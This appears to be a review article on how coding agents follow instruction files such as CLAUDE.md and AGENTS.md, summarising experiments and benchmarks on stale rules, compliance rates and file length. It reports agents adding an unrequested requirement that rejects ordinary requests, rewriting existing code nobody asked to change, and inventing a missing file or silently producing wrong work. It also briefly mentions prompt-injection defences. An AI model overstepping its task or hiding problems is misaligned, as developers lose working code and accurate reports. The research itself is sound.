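Dhuri ran each task only once, so the experiment cannot show how often Codex would add the requirement again. Dhuri had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol but launched Codex without naming a model, so Codex ran its default, GPT-6.1 Sol. The result applies to that model in one version of Codex, with one instruction file.

A single decision could also sharply lower a task's score, so the size of the loss is a poor measure of how much of the code was wrong. Each task had only 5 to 12 hidden tests, and a route that rejects ordinary requests fails most of them. Of the six affected tasks, one lost a single test out of nine and another lost four out of eight. The other four must have lost nearly 80 points each on average to produce the overall loss of 31.2 points.

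The hidden tests also reflect Dhuri's reading of the rules. Dhuri's reference solutions do not require an idempotency key on the routes where Codex lost points. A company that wanted keys on every route a program might call twice could reasonably prefer Codex's version, and that company's tests would fail the other agents. The experiment shows that a general rule can lead an agent to depart from the task description, but whether the result is worse depends on which instruction the developer would have put first.

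One could object that the problem was a badly written line, not rules files as such. Dhuri accepts that the line could be clearer, but replies that a team writes one file for several agents, and these four did not all apply the line the same way. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the loss better wording would have prevented. A rule that named the routes that need a key might have caused no loss.

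### A rule that no longer matches the code

A rule may also have become outdated since developers wrote it. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, compared a stale file with no file. Their projects contained code that followed good practices, such as storing money as whole cents. The agents had a written standard that matched the code, no written standard, or a standard that required worse practices, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly and can cause rounding errors.

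| What the agent had | Decisions that followed the better practice |
|---|---|
| Code and a matching standard | 100% |
| Code only | 33% |
| Code and a standard that required the worse practice | 0% |

The researchers ran ten trials in each condition and scored 3,385 decisions. The middle row shows how often agents complied unprompted, when they had only the existing code to copy. A correct standard raised that rate by 67 percentage points, and an outdated one reduced it to zero. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated file is better than leaving it in place. Their conclusion applies to the outdated rules, but a real file usually has correct rules too, and deleting it would remove those.

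Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested the same conflict with two recent models. They wrote 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, tests that the existing code passed, and a request for a new feature. The existing code consistently followed one set of conventions, and the instruction file prescribed the opposite ones. The feature request did not mention conventions, but the agent had to choose between the conflicting conventions four or five times to write the code.

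The choices covered 16 kinds of convention, such as how to report errors. For each kind, Xu and Wu swapped the file's convention with the code's in about half of the projects. If one project's file called for `print` and its code used `logging`, another project's file called for `logging` and its code used `print`. An agent that ignored both sources and followed its own preference would therefore match the file about half the time.

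Claude Code ran with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted each project twice without further instructions, for 160 runs in total. The agents followed the stale instruction file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in 4.2%. The rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%.

Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices for only two kinds of convention, one of which was how to store money. The file prescribed each form of a convention in about half the projects, so a result near 50% could mean that the model used its default form regardless of the file.

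### Whether the agents noticed

In one project, the instruction file told the agent to report status messages with `print()`, but the existing code used Python's `logging` module, which lets developers filter messages by importance or save them to a file. Claude Code noticed the difference when it read the code. It still used `print()` in its new code, and explained the difference in its final reply.

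Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the instruction file and the existing code in 79 of its 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. In one reply, it said the existing modules went against CLAUDE.md, as though the code were at fault. A developer who reads such a reply can at least correct the file.

Codex mentioned the conflict between AGENTS.md and the existing code in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In the kanbanlite project, the code defined the columns of a task board as an enumeration, a fixed set of named values. AGENTS.md called for plain text constants, so Codex replaced the enumeration. The project's original tests then failed because they could no longer import it.

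The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites. Xu and Wu restored the old test files before running them, so a failure may mean that Codex changed the code and its tests together, not that the new program was broken. Even so, nobody had asked for the change, and any other code that relied on the old version would have stopped working.

### A one-sentence fix

Xu and Wu repeated all the runs after adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project on that user's computer. Under this instruction, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and list each inconsistency in its final reply. They left the stale project file unchanged.

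| Measure | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-6 Sol | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs in which Codex rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

The share of choices that followed the code rose by 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). In all 160 runs with the sentence, both agents also reported the conflicts they found. In the print example, Claude Code now used `logging` and listed the inconsistencies. The whole improvement in test results came from Codex, because Codex had rewritten code in every failed run without the sentence.

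Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as a user message and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritise user instructions over tool output to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page or file to take control of an agent. On this account, a stale rule still takes priority over the code because the model treats it as a user instruction, and the added sentence works for the same reason.

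The results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. A clear instruction about which source to follow would probably change an agent's choices whatever the reason for its original behaviour. The experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues also raises a difficulty for the explanation, because its standard was in `STYLE.md`, a file that Claude Code and Codex do not load automatically. The agents probably read it with a tool, as they read the code, yet they followed it on every contested decision in 39 trials. Models may give more weight to an explicit rule than to a pattern in examples. To separate the explanations, researchers could deliver the same rule as a user message in one arm and as tool output in another.

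The sentence also depends on the code being right and the file being wrong, which was true in all 40 projects by design. Developers often write a rule because they want new code to differ from old code. For example, a project might have many unsafe database queries and a new rule that requires safe ones. An agent that followed the sentence literally would copy the unsafe queries. Xu and Wu did not test projects in which the file was correct and the code outdated, so they could not measure this harm. A narrower sentence might give the code precedence only over descriptions of existing practice, but nobody has tested that version.

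### How common these faults are

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, examined files that configure AI tools in company repositories, including instruction files. Developers had never changed 73.8% of these configuration files after adding them. The records covered only about 14 months, and an unchanged file can still be correct.

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched the instruction files of 356 public repositories for names of functions, files and other code elements that existed when developers first added the instruction file but had since disappeared. They found at least one in 23.0% of the repositories (95% interval 18.8 to 27.2). For example, an AGENTS.md in the mistral.rs project named a conversion script that no longer existed.

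Of the 18,048 references that the researchers could check, 230 (1.27%) appeared stale, and the typical affected repository had one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of these and found that 32 were actually stale. The search also missed any reference that developers had added in later edits, so the true share of affected repositories could be lower or higher than 23.0%. It did not cover outdated conventions like those in Xu and Wu's experiment, which are harder for a program to detect.

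Stale instructions also occur in closely maintained projects. Xu and Wu found that for 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React framework, one of its instruction files still listed version 18. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md in OpenAI's Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, searched for a wider range of problems. They compiled a list of six "smells", the programmers' term for visible signs that something may be wrong, from 14 online articles and looked for them in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. They used simple counts to detect two of the smells and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to detect the other four. One researcher then checked the model's answers.

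| Smell | What it means | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats style rules that an automatic checker already enforces | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | Has at least 200 lines | 42 | Simple count |
| Skill leakage | Includes specialised instructions that few tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
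| Init fossilization | Has never changed since developers added it | 24 | Simple count |
| Blind reference | Points to another document without saying what it is for | 16 | 14 |

The researchers found at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files. That figure may be slightly too high, because the 207 flags include 24 that the manual check rejected. Twenty-four files had never changed, a much smaller share than the 73.8% in company repositories, perhaps because popular public projects have more contributors to update them. A file that has never changed isn't necessarily model-generated or out of date.

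These counts do not show that the smells cause harm. Dos Santos and colleagues did not run any agents, and they drew their list from articles about good practice rather than experiments. Some of the smells may only waste space. For example, repeating a formatting rule that the checker already enforces uses tokens but does not contradict the checker. Context bloat is defined only by a file's length, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between length and task success.

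Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found an association in the opposite direction among public projects that had begun using coding agents without earlier AI tools. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. The difference is only about 1.3 times its approximate standard error, and teams that write such files may be more careful in general. The researchers present the association as a hypothesis to test.

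The effect of a stale reference probably depends on the model and on whether the task needs the missing item. Mohammadi and colleagues deleted files that contained values an agent needed. In all eight trials, Claude Code with Opus reported that it could not proceed. Codex with GPT-5 never reported this in its eight trials and produced incorrect work instead. Claude Code with Haiku, a smaller model, invented a replacement for the missing file in three of eight trials. A stale reference may not affect an agent that never needs the missing item, so Treude and Baltes propose controlled experiments that insert stale references into instruction files and measure how the agent's work changes.

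## How often agents follow written rules

In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices, but each task tested only four or five conventions. Agents given dozens of rules at once followed roughly 70% to 86% of the rules that applied and rarely satisfied all of them. These rates include rules the agents would have followed anyway. The best evidence that written rules raise compliance is an experiment in which agents attempted the same tasks with and without a written set of project norms.

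### How a benchmark judges one rule

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, built a benchmark that scores each rule separately. They took recurring requirements from public instruction files and contributor guides and added more with help from a language model, for a total of 642 rules. Each rule is narrow enough to check from the record of a run. For example, a rule might require the agent to validate its work after changing a configuration file, or forbid it to leave cache files behind.

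The benchmark has 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages and 25 to 35 rules. As in real use, the rules are spread across the system prompt, tool and skill descriptions, project files such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's messages. The tasks use 302 of the 642 rules, and 256 of those received at least one verdict.

Twelve models attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,160 runs. The researchers scored each rule in each run as a pass, a fail or no opportunity. For example, an agent that never changed a configuration file had no opportunity to follow or break a rule about configuration changes, so that rule didn't count for that run. When one missing file made an agent break several rules, the researchers counted only the most serious failure.

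Ordinary programs produced 13% of the verdicts, for example by searching the files for a text pattern or running a command. GPT-5.2 helped produce the rest by judging each rule three times from the record of the run, and the majority verdict counted.

### Separating instructed from spontaneous compliance

The simplest score is the share of verdicts that are passes. For one model, let E be the set of all its pass and fail verdicts, and let z be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then

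Acc = (sum of z over E) / (number of verdicts in E)

Spontaneous compliance raises this score, so Huang and colleagues also report against-prior accuracy, or AP-Acc. Let P be the set of rules that oppose what models do by default, and let E_P be the verdicts in E on those rules. Then

AP-Acc = (sum of z over E_P) / (number of verdicts in E_P)

To find out which rules belong in P, the researchers ran the tasks on nine models with each rule left out. They labelled a rule by its relation to default behaviour when that relation was the same for at least five models. This determined the labels for 287 rules, and most of the other labels came from the researchers' earlier judgements.

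Suppose agents follow rule A in 90% of runs with the instruction and in 85% without it. The instruction accounts for 5 percentage points of the 90%. Without it, agents broke the rule in 15% of runs, so the instruction removed a third of the violations:

(0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.33

Now suppose agents follow rule B in 60% of runs with the instruction and 5% of runs without it. The table compares the two rules, assuming equal numbers of verdicts.

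| Rule | With the instruction | Without it | Effect of the instruction | Score in Acc | Score in AP-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | +5 points | 90% | Left out |
| B | 60% | 5% | +55 points | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 75% | 45% | +30 points | 75% | 60% |

Rule A has the higher compliance rate, but the instruction raises compliance with rule B far more. AP-Acc leaves out rule A because most models follow it unprompted, yet it does not subtract rule B's 5% unprompted compliance rate. A rule that models followed unprompted in 40% of runs would still count as opposing the default, and AP-Acc would include the full compliance rate for that rule. AP-Acc therefore measures compliance with harder rules but does not estimate how much the instructions changed behavior.

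### Lower compliance with rules that oppose the default

All 12 models scored lower on rules that went against their default behaviour. The table shows seven of them, including those with the highest and lowest scores on each measure.

| Model | Acc | AP-Acc | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
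| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

The average difference over the 12 models is 5.8 points. This understates the gap between rules that oppose the default and other rules, because Acc includes both, and the opposing rules make up just over half of its verdicts. With the two groups separated, the models followed about 72% of the rules that opposed the default and about 84% of the others.

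The compliance rate was 72% on rules labelled as ones that most models break unprompted. If the labels are right, writing a rule down changes behaviour a great deal. However, only 44% of the verdicts in that group concern rules labelled from runs without the rule, so the models' default behaviour on the rest is less certain.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 re-judged a sample of 200 verdicts and agreed with the original judge on 62.1% of the 116 that could be compared. Cohen's kappa was 0.16, only slightly better than chance. People agreed with a related version of the automatic scoring on 69.0% of 919 verdicts. The lower compliance with rules that oppose the default does not depend on the judge. It also appears in the 5,013 verdicts from programs alone, where the difference averages 13.1 points and is in the same direction for every model. But a statement such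 as "Claude Opus 4.7 follows 86% of rules" applies only to this judge and these rules.

Small differences between models mean little here either. The same model's score on the same task varied by an average of 15.6 points across three rounds, more than the 13.8-point gap between the first and last models in the table.

Models complied least often with rules about their output (70.9%), such as which language to reply in, and most often with numerical limits (82.6%). In one case, two agents wrote an extra documentation file although a rule forbade it. Models broke 23.8% of the rules that required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of those that forbade an action or set a maximum. The two groups contain different rules, so the comparison does not show whether rewording a directive as a prohibition would improve compliance.

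### Project files, system prompts and user messages

Models followed 79.1% of the rules in project files, 73.6% of those in system prompts and 54.5% of those in user messages. Huang and colleagues put each rule only where a developer might plausibly write it, so the three places contained different rules. Every scored rule in the user messages opposed the default behavior, while the other places had a mixture. The lower rate for user messages therefore doesn't show that models give user messages the least weight.

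The researchers made a fairer comparison in a separate pilot with nine older models. They wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules, put the two rules in each pair in different places, and recorded which one the agent followed. In other runs they swapped the rules, so that a model's preference for one style would not favour either place. In 889 of the 916 runs, the agent clearly followed one rule over the other.

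Project files, system prompts and user messages tied for first place, ahead of tool descriptions, with skill descriptions last. The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each place a strength s and estimates the chance that place A wins against place B as

1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

The strengths were 0.65 for project files, 0.60 for user messages, 0.57 for system prompts, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. An agent would therefore follow a rule in a project file over an opposite rule in a skill description about 87% of the time, and over one in a tool description about 76% of the time. It would follow the project file over a user message an estimated 51% of the time, which is no real advantage.

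The user message comes last in the context but did not take precedence, so the models were not simply obeying the most recent instruction. However, only six of the nine models individually showed the full order, and four conflicts about style are a narrow basis for predicting what happens when more is at stake. A rule's position within a single file is a separate question, which *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) examines as part of a factorial experiment.

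### Passing most checks and passing all of them

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow all the rules they are given. The benchmark has 217 tasks in 34 environments. Each environment is a packaged, runnable project with its policy files, skill documents and sometimes saved notes from earlier sessions. The agents worked in one of three harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo or Droid.

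Each task has a checklist of yes-or-no items, with an average of 32.7 items per task and 7,098 in total. To write each checklist, the researchers had an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt the task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then proposed checks from the records of those attempts and merged them into one list. People reviewed the list with help from a model. The items cover every source of instructions the agent saw, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request, so a failed item may have nothing to do with the instruction file.

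Three models judged every item, and Ding and colleagues averaged the results into two scores. The check success rate is the share of applicable items that the agent passed, averaged over the tasks. The instance success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every applicable item. The table shows five of the eight models tested.

| Model | Checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
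|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

Much of the gap between the two columns comes from the length of the checklist. If an agent had an 85.6% chance of passing each of 33 items, and the items were independent, it would pass all of them in only 0.6% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed all of them in 28.1% of tasks, so its failures must have clustered in some of the tasks. In the tasks where it failed at least one item, it passed an average of about 80% of the items, so it broke an average of six or seven rules. To pass all 33 items in half of the tasks, an agent would need about a 98% chance of passing each one, again assuming independence.

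The strict score is also sensitive to judging errors. A judge that wrongly failed 1% of items, at random, would mark about 28% of perfect runs as failures. The share of fully compliant runs may therefore be somewhat higher than in the table, although missed violations would have the opposite effect. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also tested, but neither gave itself a higher strict score than both of the other judges did. Some of the researchers work at MiniMax, whose M2.1 model came second.

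Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 28.4% of its tasks in Claude Code, 20.0% in Kilo and 40.2% in Droid. The choice of harness may matter, but some of the difference could come from the tasks. The overall averages imply that Claude Code ran most of them, so the three harnesses did not run the same set.

### Whether written norms raise compliance

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' compliance both with and without written norms, which neither of the previous benchmarks does in its scores. It also tests whether the code works. Its benchmark, RepoNormBench, has 121 feature requests from six fairly small Python projects. The researchers compiled 160 norms from the projects' documentation, settings, code and tests, with help from language models. On average, 8.5 norms apply to each task.

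One of the projects is Jinja, which turns templates into text. Its contribution guide requires a changelog entry for every code change. In one run without written norms, Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to a Jinja filter, wrote tests for it and updated the documentation. The change passed all 171 functional checks, but the agent had not updated the changelog.

The agents worked under three conditions:

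- With no added text, the agent had the task and the project, including any contribution guide that the project already had.
- With norms, the agent could also read a folder of Markdown pages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had extracted the norms from the project beforehand, without seeing the tasks or the researchers' list of 160. The pages give each rule with its scope, conditions and evidence.
- With documentation, the agent could read pages about the same project from CodeWiki, a tool that generates explanations of code. This arm works somewhat like a neutral file, although the explanations may also mention some norms.

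He et al. tested three models in the mini-SWE-agent harness, with one run per task under each condition. Programs checked whether the agents followed the norms. "Contribution norms" in the table covers tests, documentation, changelogs, notes in the code, style and type annotations.

| Measure and model | No added text | Documentation | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All norms: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% |
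| All norms: Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9% | 62.2% | 68.7% |
| All norms: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Contribution norms: DeepSeek | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
| Contribution norms: Qwen | 32.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |
| Contribution norms: Gemini | 25.3% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Tasks solved: DeepSeek | 59.5% | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| Tasks solved: Qwen | 44.6% | 44.6% | 52.1% |
| Tasks solved: Gemini | 30.6% | 37.2% | 36.4% |

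Giving agents the norms raised overall compliance by 4.7 to 7.1 percentage points and compliance with contribution norms by 8.0 to 15.4 points. The abstract's larger figures, 7% to 11% and 32% to 45%, express the same gains as relative improvements. For every model, the 95% intervals for both gains lie entirely above zero. Compliance with norms about the code's behaviour changed little, because agents already satisfied 88% to 96% of them without being given them.

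The documentation barely changed compliance, so extra text about the project does not explain the gain. Agents also had access to some of this information before, since Jinja's changelog rule was already in its contribution guide. The norms pages put such rules in one place and stated them as obligations.

Compliance rose even though the generated pages fully covered only 22% of the researchers' 160 norms and partly covered another 18%. In a sample of 300 entries, 14% contained at least one error. More complete pages might raise compliance further, but an agent can also overlook a rule among many entries, and the researchers did not test agents with a fuller set.

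There was no sign that following the norms reduced functional correctness. All three models solved more tasks with the norms, by 5.8 to 9.1 points, but none of the gains was significant (p = 0.052 for DeepSeek, 0.136 for Qwen and 0.248 for Gemini, before correction for multiple comparisons). The p-value for Gemini implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14, so a small loss remains possible. DeepSeek and Gemini also solved more tasks with the CodeWiki documentation, so any real gain may come from project information in general rather than the norms specifically.

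Even with the norms, few solutions passed every functional test and every norm check. DeepSeek produced ten in 121 tasks, Qwen six and Gemini two. Without the norms, they produced four, three and one. Across all three models, agents with the norms used about 34% more tokens and 25% more time, although some token records are missing.

The norm checks were more reliable than the language-model judge in Harness-IF. He et al. tested them on changes they had written to comply with a norm or to break it. The checks passed all the compliant changes and caught 302 of 341 violations. All 39 misses involved misleading documentation, because the checks could detect whether an agent had changed the documentation but not whether the new text was true.

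The agents also had to choose which pages to read, whereas a harness loads an instruction file automatically. The models were small, and the same team designed both the norms method and the benchmark.

### Checking instructions against real commits

In a benchmark, researchers choose the rules and the tasks. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, instead took instructions from real projects and checked them against commits that coding agents had made there. They collected 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 public repositories, and linked each commit to the version of the instruction file in force at the time. They then turned the instructions into scripts:

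1. A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, listed 14,902 candidate instructions. It kept those that were explicit, asked for a concrete action and left a trace in the project's files, and described what a compliant commit would look like. This left 6,552 instructions.
2. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, wrote ten scripts for each instruction. It also invented ten pairs of commits, with one commit in each pair that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on at least 60% of the pairs it got right. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions.
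3. Each script ran only on commits that touched a relevant type of file, because a rule about Python names says nothing about a commit that changes only a settings file. The researchers found at least one suitable commit for 2,053 instructions, and made 18,594 checks in all.

The 2,053 instructions are 13.8% of the original candidates and are not a random sample. The files in a commit do not show whether an agent followed a clear instruction such as "Run the linter". Instructions about building and running the project made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete ones, but only 2.9% of those whose effects were visible in those files. The researchers also obtained scripts for only 48.5% of the security instructions, compared with 75.6% of those about configuration. The results therefore mostly concern how the code, tests and documentation look, and seldom how the agent worked. They also leave out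 project policies on AI contributions, such as bans and disclosure requirements, which other researchers have tested separately.

The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but few individual instructions had a rate close to that. Across the commits checked, agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%.

Part of this split comes from small samples. Half of the instructions had three or fewer suitable commits, and 540 had exactly one, which allows only a rate of 0% or 100%. But among the 819 instructions with at least five suitable commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

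Faulty scripts could also produce such a split. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example as a requirement. If an instruction file gave `test_parser.py` as an example of a good name for a test file, a script with this fault might require that exact name and fail almost every commit. Scripts also erred the opposite way, with 62.3% of the accepted scripts passing a commit that contained nothing relevant. A script with either fault tends to give the same result for every commit, so some findings that agents "always" or "never" followed a rule may reflect the script and not the agent. Voria and colleagues could not determine which kind of error had the larger effect on the average.

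The scripts also examined whole files, not just the lines the agent had changed. An agent could therefore fail a check because of a violation that predated its work, or pass because an earlier developer had followed the rule.

Agents complied less often with instructions about testing (49.2%) than with those about how to write the code (63.6%). Copilot's average compliance (66.0%) was higher than Claude Code's (52.2%) or Codex's (51.2%), but the three agents worked in different repositories with different mixes of instructions. The comparison groups commits by agent rather than by model.

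### Why agreement is not effect

The commit study has no baseline of commits made without an instruction file, so it cannot separate a rule's effect from compliance that would have happened anyway. Suppose a file calls for camelCase method names, such as `sendInvoice`, in a project where every existing method already has such a name. An agent that copies the surrounding code will comply in every commit, and would do so even if developers deleted the rule. Voria and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that project-specific instructions are less likely to match an agent's defaults, but they could not test this without a baseline.

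A rule that agents never followed had no benefit on the commits checked, provided that the script was correct, because a compliance rate of zero cannot be higher than the rate without the rule. For a rule that agents always followed, the effect could be anywhere from zero to 100 points.

The average may also be low because developers write down rules that agents keep breaking, which would be harder to follow than a random selection. An instruction that raised compliance from 5% to 40% would look like a failure in the commit data, but it would have more effect than one that agents followed in 95% of commits with or without it.

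### Comparisons between whole projects

*Toward Instructions-as-Code* (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) studied pull requests written by coding agents and compared projects rather than individual rules. Projects that increased their merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers accept, had substantially longer instruction files with more sections and subsections.

This is a weak basis for advising developers to write longer files. The teams chose what to write, and those that maintain long, well-organised files may also describe their tasks more clearly or give agents more suitable work. Teams may also have added to their files because agents had already become useful to them. A higher merge rate doesn't show that agents followed the files either, since reviewers may accept changes that break written rules. Arabat and Sayagh describe the work as a first exploration.

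The same selection problem affects *A Few Pages of Markdown*, in which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that code complexity grew more slowly in projects with configuration files for AI tools. Comparing each project with its own past would remove stable differences between teams. But a team may add the file in the same month that it adopts a new agent or changes its review process, and the comparison could not separate the file's effect from the effects of those changes.

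The person who starts the agent can also differ. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), owners and members of a repository launched a larger share of agent-written pull requests than of other pull requests. Reviewers may treat an owner's changes differently from a stranger's, but the person's standing in the repository accounted for at most about a tenth of the differences between repositories. An instruction file was in force in 169 of the 316 repositories (53.5%) and applied to 44.0% of the agents' pull requests. A project could avoid the selection problem by withholding its instruction file from a random half of its agent sessions and comparing the results.

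## File length, rule position and session length

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (May 2026), McMillan measured how often Claude Code followed one trivial rule while varying the length of the instruction file, the rule's position in it and the other files around it. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. Compliance varied far more from task to task, and tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session.

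### A rule that agents never follow unprompted

The rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment has no effect when the program runs. A script can find it by parsing the code, so nobody has to judge whether the agent complied.

The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. In each session, Claude Code received one request and worked on it without further messages. Most sessions used Sonnet 4.6 on a TypeScript starter project for websites. McMillan repeated a few conditions with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and on Umami, a larger web-analytics program also written in TypeScript. Each condition had 50 sessions, divided among five tasks.

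Without an instruction file, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to none of its 524 functions. With a 250-line CLAUDE.md that had the rule on its second line, it added the comment to 67.7% of 529 functions. Because the baseline was zero, the compliance rate is also the effect of the rule. The three other baselines without a file, on Umami and with the two Opus models, were also zero, for a total of 0 of 1,669 functions.

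The size of the effect depended on the project and the model. With the same file, compliance was 56.7% on the Umami project, 54.9% with Opus 4.6 and 82.0% with Opus 4.7. However, Opus 4.7 ran in a newer version of Claude Code with a different reasoning setting. McMillan also excluded from the compliance rate 38 of the 150 Opus 4.7 sessions, in which the model responded with a question instead of code.

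The agent mentioned the rule in only 9.7% of the main sessions with a file. When it did, it still left the comment off 28% of its functions, so acknowledging a rule does not guarantee compliance. After allowing for differences between tasks, McMillan found no clear link between compliance and the share of tests that passed.

### Length, position, arrangement and contradiction

The table shows the compliance rates for Sonnet 4.6 on the starter project. The p-values come from a statistical model that accounts for similarities between functions from the same session, because an agent that overlooks the rule often does so for several functions in a row.

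| What varied | Compliance rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 lines: 60.0%; 100 lines: 65.2%; 250 lines: 67.7%; 500 lines: 64.0% | 0.16 |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | line 2: 67.7%; line 63: 63.2%; line 128: 64.0%; line 187: 64.0%; line 250: 61.8% | 0.83 |
| Arrangement of files | CLAUDE.md only: 67.7%; with AGENTS.md: 68.2%; with AGENTS.md and two CLAUDE.md files in subfolders: 61.7% | 0.19 |
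| Contradicting rule in a second file | absent: 63.7%; present: 64.1% | 0.76 |

The 67.7% in the first three rows comes from the same 50 sessions. If those sessions did unusually well by chance, every alternative would look slightly worse than it is. McMillan also tested three combinations, such as a long file with the rule at the bottom, and found no significant effect.

Since a high p-value does not prove that a change has no effect, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

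BF = (probability of the data if there is an effect) / (probability of the data if there is none)

The data were about 10 times as probable if length had no effect as if it had one (Bayes factor 0.096). For contradiction, the ratio was about 19 (Bayes factor 0.053).

The strength of that evidence depends on how large an effect the researcher expects beforehand. For contradiction, the standard calculation treated a fall from 64% to about 19%, or a rise to about 93%, as quite plausible. Data showing almost no change easily favour "no effect" over an alternative that allows such large changes. When McMillan assumed much smaller effects, the advantage of "no effect" shrank to about 5 to 1 for both length and contradiction. A loss of two or three points remains possible. The calculation for length also assumed a steady rise or fall, so it provides little evidence on whether compliance peaks at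 a medium length.

The experiment doesn't settle whether a rule's position or the arrangement of files affects compliance. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than on the second (p = 0.055), and 6.0 points lower with the most complicated arrangement than with a single file (p = 0.053). Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the true loss could be anything from zero to about 12 points. McMillan is therefore mistaken in writing that the experiment rules out effects larger than about 6 points.

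A later paper, *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), describes the effect of length, structure and instruction placement on compliance as negligible. The data do not support a claim that strong about placement or the number of files.

### Whether the agent saw the contradicting rule

The result for contradiction has another possible explanation. The rule about the comment was in CLAUDE.md, and the contradicting rule was in AGENTS.md, which Claude Code 2.1.92, the version used in the main experiment, did not yet support. Unless CLAUDE.md imported AGENTS.md, the contradicting rule would have reached the model only if the agent happened to open that file.

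If the model never saw the contradiction, the experiment shows only that an unread file does no harm. An unread file would also explain why adding AGENTS.md changed compliance by just half a point. McMillan notes that a more direct contradiction, repeating the original rule's wording, might have had an effect.

Claude Code can load rules from both the user's own folder and the project. According to Soldani, neither set overrides the other, and Claude may follow either one when they conflict.

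### Short files and key rules first

Anthropic advises developers to keep each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files take up more context and "reduce adherence". McMillan's results do not support the claim about adherence, at least for files of up to 500 lines. Compliance was lowest with the 25-line file, although the difference between it and the other files could be due to chance.

The tested range covers most real files. The 250-line file had about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, so a 500-line file would have 3,000 to 4,500 words at three-quarters of a word per token. About nine in ten of the instruction sets Zarzycki counted have no more than 3,000 words. The experiment provides no evidence about files of several thousand lines.

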